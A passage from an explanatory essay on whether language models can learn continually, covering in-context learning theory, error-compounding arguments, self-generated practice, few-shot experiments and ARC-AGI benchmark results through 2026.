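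Another commenter attributed the problem to the transformer architecture. In one pass, a transformer can carry out only about as many steps of gradient descent as it has layers, whatever method trained it. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, has no such limit. Byrnes accepted that a state of a billion numbers could in principle serve as another network's weights, but he doubted that training would find the right update rule or that running it would be practical. One reader trained a small recurrent network on 50 steps of a standard method for choosing between slot machines and reported that it kept learning until step 100. That method only has to keep a few running totals, so it is much simpler than learning to play Breakout. If this objection is right, researchers could keep next-token prediction and change only the architecture.

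### How prediction can train a learner

A stronger reply to Byrnes is that training on prediction already produces a learning procedure, in-context learning. The start of a document usually helps predict the rest. For example, an invented name may appear again, or the later rows of a table may follow the format of the first. A model that adapts to what it has just read therefore gets a lower loss, so pretraining favours weights that make it adapt.

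Researchers have worked out what such a procedure might look like. Suppose the context contains $M$ examples in which an unknown rule $w$ turns an input $x_i$ into a number $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. If one starts with a guess of zero for $w$ and takes a single step of gradient descent of size $\eta$, the new guess is

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i$$

and the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

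$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The second formula compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by similarity. A transformer's attention layers do much the same. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can carry out exactly this step, and several layers can carry out several steps. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the learned rule $w_1$ exists only in the activations.

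Others describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with a range of possible tasks and uses the context to work out which one it faces. Suppose that, from its training data, a model gives a 10% chance that an office files by client number first and a 90% chance that it files by date first. It then sees one correctly filed folder, which certainly fits the first scheme and would fit the second only one time in twenty. The chance of the first scheme rises to

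$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

A single demonstration has raised the probability the model gives the scheme from 10% to 69%, which counts as one-shot learning on a lenient definition. But under the same formula, if the model initially gave a scheme zero probability, no amount of evidence would raise it. This limitation worries Byrnes, who thinks that truly new fields of knowledge start at zero.

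Both accounts describe a model learning one task at a time, whereas an assistant at work meets many. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that reads several tasks in a row, each with its own rule $w_s$. By task $t$, it predicts with roughly the average of all the rules so far. Even with unlimited examples, and taking the simplest kind of inputs, this leaves an error of

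$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s - w_t \right\rVert^2$$

If the first task is to multiply by 1 and the second is to multiply by −1, a model that averages the two rules multiplies by 0. It then does no better on the second task than if it had seen no examples. More examples of each task reduce the random error but not the error caused by averaging.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They showed it examples of judging whether a film review was positive, then examples of sorting news by topic, and then asked it to judge another review. With one example of each task, accuracy on reviews fell from 93% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 19 examples of each, accuracy still fell from 92% to 54%. Showing the model reviews before news had a milder effect, lowering accuracy on the news task by 16 percentage points with one example of each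 and not at all with 19.

This is a limit in principle for the simplified transformer, but it doesn't directly apply to large models, which have many layers and a form of attention that can pick out the relevant examples and nearly ignore the rest. The Qwen result shows that the problem occurs in a real model, but it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The forgetting also differs from catastrophic forgetting because the old examples are still in the context. A harness that removed the news stories before the next review might well reverse most of it.

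### Errors that compound

If a frozen model has to learn by writing to itself, mistakes in what it writes become more important. Yann LeCun has long argued that such mistakes pile up. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. A text of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

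$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, this is about 0.37 at $n = 1{,}000$ tokens and about one in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. LeCun openly stated the assumption that errors are independent. The slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* include the words "assuming independence of errors", and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in an interview the year before.

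Even if all its assumptions hold, LeCun's formula rules out only texts of unlimited length. A model can manage any particular length if its error rate $e$ is low enough. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the chance of success falls to a half after roughly $0.69/e$ tokens, which is about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length a model can manage. METR's rising time horizons could occur even if the formula held exactly, as long as developers kept lowering $e$.

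The picture changes more if the model can notice and fix its mistakes. Miranda proposes an alternative with two states, on track and off track. Let $r$ be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone off track gets back on. Then the chance of being on track after $n$ tokens is

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula again. Otherwise the chance levels off. For $e = 0.001$:

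| Chance of recovery at each token | On track after 1,000 tokens | On track after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99% |

These are the chances that the model ends on track, whether or not it made mistakes along the way. Only the ending matters for a mathematical proof, because the model can delete a false start, but noticing a mistake doesn't undo it when an assistant has emailed the wrong client or a robot has dropped a glass.

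Recovery must also remain possible after every error. If a model repaired half of its errors immediately and never repaired the others, the exponential formula would still hold, with half the error rate. The chance of success at 1,000 tokens would be 61% instead of 37%, but it would fall to 37% by 2,000 tokens.

Real agents may be somewhere between the two cases. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents that operated websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, so LeCun's third assumption, that errors are permanent, is false for about half of these errors. The agents recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks (46% to 66%, depending on the model) and 33% on web tasks. The models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5) are no longer the best available. Duan and colleagues counted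 an error as unrecovered if the agent hadn't fixed it by the end of the recording, so the agents might have fixed some of these with more time.

The assumption of independence fails too, but this doesn't always help the model. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few "key" tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, depend on distant context, and that the rest become almost error-free as context builds up. Reliability then depends on the number of key tokens, $k$. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key ones, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are always right. The text is correct about 40% of the time. What happens at 10,000 tokens depends on how $k$ grows:

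- If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the chance falls to about 0.01%.
- If $k$ grows with the square root of the length, it falls to about 6%.
- If $k$ stops growing, it stays at 40%.

The argument by Arbuzov and colleagues holds only if $k$, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the length of the text, but the evidence they cite is mostly about the share of key tokens in ordinary text. If that share stayed constant as the text got longer, the probability of a correct answer would still decline exponentially, as LeCun argues, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

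*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a simplified model of how errors spread. In that model, exponential decline is unavoidable if each part of a text depends on everything before it, and is the worst case if each part depends only on what comes shortly before it. The paper uses poetry and computer code as examples and treats code as more resistant to errors, though a wrong definition early in a program can break something thousands of lines later.

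Errors can also compound. In a rough model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each mistake left in the context makes the next one more likely, so the error rate at step $t$ is about $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$. With a starting rate $\bar{q}$ of 0.1% and a context effect $c$ of 1%, the rate reaches 0.7% by step 200. The paper doesn't estimate $c$ for any real model, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the mechanism is a concern for notes, because a false note can mislead every later session that reads it.

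*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared how well three older models find and correct their own mistakes with no outside signal. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), GPT-3.5 got 66% of problems right at first and then corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest of the three got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the problems a strong model gets wrong are the hard ones. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, the stronger model would still have finished ahead, with about 95% right compared with 75% for GPT-3.5.

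An outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, makes it much easier for a model to recover from errors. Training also affects recovery. Published text is mostly finished work and contains few examples of writers correcting their mistakes. In RLVR, the model is trained on its own attempts, including mistakes, and is rewarded if it recovers in time. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against prediction alone than against prediction combined with RLVR and tools.

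### A world too big to learn in advance

While LeCun wants a new architecture, Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have founded a company together, want agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives their reason, the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, which it has to keep updating. Sutton considers all learning continual, so he finds the phrase "continual learning" redundant.

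It is hard to dispute that a world containing many agents and much else can't fit inside one of them. In principle, then, any fixed approximation of the world will fall short somewhere, whatever the budget. For example, no pretraining run could have included a filing scheme that an accounting firm made up last week. Even if the world never changed, an agent with limited memory would do well to replace what it knew about the last town it visited with details of the one it is in now.

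But something weaker than Sutton's programme would satisfy the argument, which requires only that something update, not that the weights do. Writing a note about the filing scheme counts as an update, as does adding to the context window or training the next version of the model on newer data. To show that these aren't enough, one would need to know how much new experience a job involves and how quickly the agent has to absorb it. If a person at work takes in 40,000 tokens a day, three years come to about 44 million, or 22 times the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap is large, but better hardware and good notes might close it. Showing that 44 million tokens of context are a poor substitute for three years of changing weights would require Byrnes's argument or a similar one.

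### Automating the practice

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, shares much of this pessimism about context. He thinks in-context learning could never produce, for example, a chess player as good as the best people, and that RLVR is the only way language models acquire deep skills. People still choose those skills and build the practice tasks before the model's release. Nesov suggests having AI do this too.

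A model working through an unfamiliar textbook could identify the points it has trouble with, turn them into problems with checkable answers, and train on those problems. That training would then enable it to set itself harder ones. The method works only if the model can state a problem and recognise a right answer before it can find that answer itself.

Nesov estimates that developers have room for a great many such tasks:

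1. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months.
2. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 300 trillion tokens.
3. A task with 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each uses 320,000 tokens.
4. Three months therefore cover nearly a billion tasks.

On these figures, a task costs about $3.20, which is cheap for a developer whose model will serve millions of people. But a thousand practice tasks on one firm's filing scheme would cost $3,200, while a note about the scheme would cost almost nothing.

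Getting the right answers is the harder problem. In a typical practice environment described by Epoch AI, the model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. To automate this, the AI would have to produce the reference solution too. The assistant at the accounting firm could easily invent a tax letter that is also eleven years old. But if the employee never explained whether it belongs with the tax letters or in the second archive, the assistant can't write the reference solution, and training on its own guess would only make it more confident in it.

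A critic in the same discussion made this point more generally, arguing that building a good curriculum takes knowledge of the subject. The critic doubted that choosing the right lessons is a single skill that carries over from one field to another. Nesov thinks it is, because people manage to set priorities in new fields and refine them as they learn. This seems to be the main disagreement, and unlike most of the arguments above, it should be fairly easy to test. A model could write its own practice tasks in a field its developers know nothing about, and experts in that field could examine them.

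Byrnes would count Nesov's loop as a real learning algorithm because it changes the weights, but he predicts that language models confined to such a loop could not invent useful new concepts and train themselves to use them. He also thinks that successes in mathematics are a poor guide to whether they could, because a proof checker gives the models reliable external feedback, and people did mathematics for centuries without one.

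Nesov expects automated RLVR to work first inside AI companies, while they train the next version of a model, and thinks running it after release would be much harder. If so, Monday's lesson would enter the weights of the accounting firm's assistant only with the developer's next release, and only if the developer had heard about the filing scheme.

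## Experiments on learning from one or a few examples

Much of the dispute over Byrnes's argument is about how far in-context learning can go, which experiments can measure. Most of these experiments test one-shot skill learning only under the lenient reading.

### What an example did for GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as its context window would hold, usually between 10 and 100.

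| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 34% | 66% | 80% |
| Remove stray symbols from a word | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Spell a reversed word forwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

One example made GPT-3 more than five times as accurate at removing stray symbols from words. GPT-3 had already learned the words in training, so the example may mainly have specified the task rather than taught a new skill. No number of examples gave it the ability to handle reversed words, probably because the model receives pieces of words instead of letters.

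Sewon Min and colleagues tested this interpretation in 2022 by giving models examples with random answers, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative regardless of their content. Accuracy typically fell by five percentage points or less. Apparently, the models used the examples to identify the subject and format, and could already judge a review.

Larger models do seem to learn more than that. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently swapped the labels in the examples, so a model that learned from them would call a glowing review negative. Small models mostly ignored the swap, but the largest followed it, including Google's PaLM, which had only been pretrained. This provides a little of the missing evidence on how one-shot learning changes with scale, and it favours the scaling hypothesis. However, swapping two familiar labels is about the simplest new rule a model could learn.

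### Induction heads

Researchers have found part of the machinery behind in-context learning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied "induction heads", which *Agentic Large Language Models* treats as the prototypical circuit inside a language model. An attention head is a component that lets the model fetch information from earlier positions in the text. Suppose the text so far consists of five tokens:

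`Mira` `Voss` `signed` `.` `Mira`

The model has never met anyone called Mira Voss. It can still predict the next token in three steps:

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The second position now holds "Voss, preceded by Mira".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final position searches for places preceded by "Mira" and finds the second position.
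3. It copies the token there, "Voss", into the prediction and so raises its probability.

These heads can work from a single earlier occurrence of a token, and some also match tokens that are merely similar. After one example of a tax letter going into a separate folder, a model could therefore use the same mechanism for the next tax letter.

The circuit needs at least two layers, and Olsson's team found that one-layer models didn't develop it. In larger models it appeared within a short stretch early in pretraining, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this benefit, which is good evidence that the heads cause it. For large models the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

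So next-token prediction alone can produce a mechanism that learns from one example. Byrnes could accept this, because copying a name or even a loose pattern doesn't require a new concept.

### A language from one grammar book

The experiment closest to Byrnes's proposed test with linear algebra textbooks used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked for new translations. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google put the whole grammar book in the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported translations into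 Kalamang nearly as good as that person's.

Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the book's example sentences from its grammar explanations and found that nearly all the benefit to translation came from the examples. That supports Byrnes's suspicion that models make poor use of a textbook, at least for 2024 models. It isn't his experiment, though, because the models had already read about verbs, suffixes and word order in hundreds of other languages.

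### ARC puzzles

Text makes it hard to know what a model has seen before. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of visual puzzles designed to need very little prior knowledge. Researchers now call it ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five, and a hidden rule turns the input of each pair into the output. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. Here is a made-up one, smaller and easier than most, with letters for red, green and blue:

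```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
R . .      . . .       . G .      . . .       . R .      ? ? ?
. . B  ->  . . .       . . .  ->  . . .       . B .  ->  ? ? ?
. . .      R . B       G . .      G G .       . . .      ? ? ?
```

In the first pair, the red and blue cells move down to the bottom row, each in its own column. In the second, one green cell moves down and the other is already on the bottom row. The test has a red cell directly above a blue one. Most people would say the cells fall, so blue lands on the bottom row and red stops on top of it, in the centre of the grid.

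The demonstrations don't prove that the coloured cells fall. The rule "send every coloured cell to the bottom row" fits both pairs equally well, but on the test it would put red and blue in the same cell. People prefer the falling rule because they have spent years among solid objects. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) point out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that a program can reproduce every demonstration and still get the test wrong.

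People and models make similar mistakes on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers to these puzzles and searched for small edits to a correct program that would produce exactly those answers. They found such edits for about half of the errors they considered, for both people and models. Both groups tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that explained only some of the demonstrations, such as choosing the rightmost object when the rule was to choose the rarest. The amount of reasoning a model did predicted how much it oversimplified. This is some evidence that reasoning models infer rules, but the programs only describe the rule behind an answer and can't show how a person or model arrived at it.

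ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format and harder rules. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every puzzle was solvable by people with no training, though this doesn't mean a typical person could solve all of them.

### From 5% to 98.5%

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the early scores below in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the later ones in *Results*.

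| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | not yet released |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | not yet released |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | not yet released |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | not yet released |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Over four years, larger models raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by five points. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then raised it by seventy. ARC Prize concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced this result. According to ARC Prize, earlier models retrieved a stored procedure that matched the prompt, whereas o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning until it had assembled a procedure for the puzzle it was given.

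The jump is evidence against the claim that next-token prediction is enough, at least at any scale developers had tried. It fits the broader claim about prediction plus RLVR much better. ARC Prize's conclusion that the result "proves that architecture is everything" doesn't follow, because its description of o3's search was openly speculative and an OpenAI researcher had described the previous model in the series as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

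OpenAI had also helped the preview by training it on 75% of the public practice puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53% at medium effort. The preview learned from as few examples as a person does, but it needed far more computation. At the higher setting it produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $4,560, while a person would do the puzzle for about $5.

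AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 about a year later. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq built around another model had reached 54%, according to ARC Prize. Eleven months later GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. In 2024 ARC Prize had guessed that a smart person would score over 95%.

It is unclear how much of the models' success on ARC comes from learning from a few examples and how much comes from practice. The test puzzles are hidden, but the public ones are widely available online, and developers can generate millions more. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that a model can overfit by learning the benchmark's general style. In one case, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, for example) although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A person solving their first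 ARC puzzle has no such familiarity with the benchmark. The high scores show that models can infer an unfamiliar rule when the format is very familiar. ARC Prize changed the format completely for ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver explores games without instructions.

### How the offline contest systems work

The annual ARC Prize contest removes some of the advantages of the big commercial models. Under the *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules, entries run without internet access and may give two answers per test grid, and winners must publish their code. Each entry has at most twelve hours on four modest processors to attempt 240 hidden puzzles.

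The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize.

Earlier leaders mostly relied on test-time training. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, the system can hide one and train on predicting it from the other two, then repeat with a different one hidden. It also rotates, reflects and recolours the grids, which turns three examples into hundreds. After this training, it solves several altered versions of the test, reverses the alterations and takes the most common answer. In *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), altering the test and voting on the answers multiplied the score by 2.6, and training on each puzzle roughly tripled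 it again. ARC Prize records that a team from MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with test-time training in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%.

Several newer systems use a reasoning model that writes programs. Frieder (2026) describes one in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard:

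1. Several copies of the model work separately, and each writes a program meant to turn every input grid into its output.
2. Each copy runs and tests its program.
3. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

On the made-up puzzle above, one copy might write a program that makes cells fall, and another might write one that sends them to the bottom row. Both programs would pass the demonstrations, so the refiner would have to detect that the second one makes two cells collide.

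Much of the improvement came from engineering of this kind. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it. They let the model think at length about every puzzle once before trying any puzzle twice, and had it write a program after each answer as a check. The new score is close to what the same model gets with no time limit.

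Extra practice helped less. For a 4-billion-parameter model that already used test-time training, Nguyen and Trinh found that further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but training on these gave no improvement over training on the real ones. This is mild evidence against Amodei's claim that broad practice transfers. But the artificial puzzles looked unlike real ones. Only 10% of their outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had also already trained on a great many artificial puzzles.

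Systems can get middling ARC scores without pretraining, so such scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch with next-token prediction on about a thousand puzzles and no other text. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching through programs. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder's system and the commercial models score far higher, and all start from pretrained language models, so broad pretraining probably contributes something that practice on puzzles doesn't.

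### The same lesson in the weights

A model can use a fact after reading it once in its context, but it may need to see the fact in many forms during training before it can use it from its weights. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 with invented biographies. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the model memorised the text but correctly answered only about 10% of questions about people left out of its question-answering training. When each biography appeared in five wordings with the sentences in different orders, it correctly answered about 97%.

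In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues measured how much training text a model needs to learn from real documents. They tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from memory about 265 articles and books, which contained about 1.3 million tokens. Training on the documents themselves left its score slightly below the 39.5% it had achieved beforehand. The team then had another model write 455 million tokens about how the people and things in the documents were related, and training on that text raised the score to 56.2%. The original model scored about 60% when it could look up passages.

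That is around 350 tokens of restatement for every token of source text. At the same ratio, the accounting firm's 300-word filing scheme would become about 100,000 words of training text. The ratio isn't fixed, since Yang's team kept adding text to see how far the score would rise, and a simple rule may need less.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used invented facts to compare fine-tuning with learning in context. A model fine-tuned on a statement such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" often couldn't conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp, but it usually could when the statements were in its context. Fine-tuning worked much better once the researchers had the model draw such conclusions in context and added them to the training data. Catastrophic forgetting is therefore only part of the difficulty of moving a lesson into the weights, because someone,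 or the model itself, also has to work out what the lesson implies and add those implications to the training data.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Sceptics often compare the total amount of data that children and models learn from. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, a contest to train models on that much text. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many.

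The essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a similar comparison for skills. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then, by the essay's figure, played against itself for 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. In January 2019 DeepMind said that each agent in an earlier version had played for up to 200 years, which would make the ratio about nine. The larger figure probably combines the playing time of the many agents that trained against one another.

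The main objection is that a newborn doesn't start from random weights. Amodei told Patel that pretraining is more like something between human evolution and a person's own learning. On that view, the 11 trillion words correspond to both evolution and upbringing, and the fair comparison is between an adult and a finished model when both encounter something new.

However, evolution can't have supplied what pretraining supplies. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. The genome is too small to hold that much knowledge, so people must inherit mostly a way of learning, along with some useful biases. If so, the comparison with evolution partly supports the sceptics, who say the models lack an efficient way of learning.

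LeCun includes what children see when he compares their data with a language model's. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3's training text is about 60 trillion bytes. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without any visual data, so sight can't explain much of the gap between how much language children and models need.

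The essay argues that the need for data will keep AI out of many jobs. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy, for example, and a learner that needs thousands of times more practice than a person will never have enough. This follows only if the model needs that much practice for each new skill. GPT-6.2 works out the rule of an ARC puzzle from the same few grids that a person gets, so it doesn't need that much practice for new combinations of familiar ideas. The essay also inferred that language models barely generalise because none had produced a correct new idea, but in 2026 some did, most famously when Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Results from Yang's team suggest that models still need a lot of practice to learn a skill that lasts beyond the session.

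## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with worked examples chosen to show the rule. Outside a test, people often have to find their own examples by trying something and seeing what happens. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests this kind of learning with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win.

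### What the player sees

The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. Each appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. A model receives each frame as text, with a short prompt telling it little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

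In a public game called ls20, the player has to carry a symbol across a map to a goal, and the level ends only if the symbol matches the one the goal requires. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the game gets harder. On level 2, the player has to rotate the symbol along the way and has limited energy, which yellow stations refill once each. Level 3 has a marker that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to meet it at the right moment.

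Every game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The player must therefore apply rules worked out on one level to harder variations on the next, which a single ARC puzzle doesn't require.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and each person could try a game only once. About ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished it.

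ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did.

The baseline is also higher than the average tester's performance. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. momom2, a LessWrong user, called the advertised contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. That seems too harsh, since people finished 42% of their attempts when the best models were scoring under 1%. But a model that scores 100% does considerably better than a typical person. OpenAI later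 estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scoring a level

Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the model took. The model's score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

If the game has $n$ levels and the model completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

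The benchmark score is the average over all games. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* has the square outside the cap, but the paper's text limits a level to 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares first.)

For example, Claude Opus 4.7 completed level 1 of the game ka59 in 37 actions and got no further. ARC Prize gave it 2.04% for the game, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. The calculation goes as follows:

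1. The level score is $(28/37)^2$, or about 0.57.
2. The game has seven levels with weights from 1 to 7, which add up to 28, so level 1 is worth 1/28 of the game.
3. The game score is 0.57 divided by 28, or about 2.04%.

If Opus had been equally efficient on all seven levels, it would have scored 57%. A model that finishes every level in twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

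Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much computation it takes to learn from that experience.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's official scores come from 55 games that it doesn't publish. The "Standard" harness below carries forward only the notes the model writes, and the "Provider Adapter" uses the model developer's tools for managing context.

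| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not stated |
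| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | not stated |

Most models are still far behind. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model that can infer a rule from good examples can't necessarily find the evidence for itself. Systems built for the annual contest have a harder task because they must finish within nine hours. One described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on the contest's hidden games.

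### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It found that the most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what the action was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip it, but it never connected the two facts.

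The models also mistook the games for games in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout and used its moves to test that idea. On other games, it switched between interpreting them as Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

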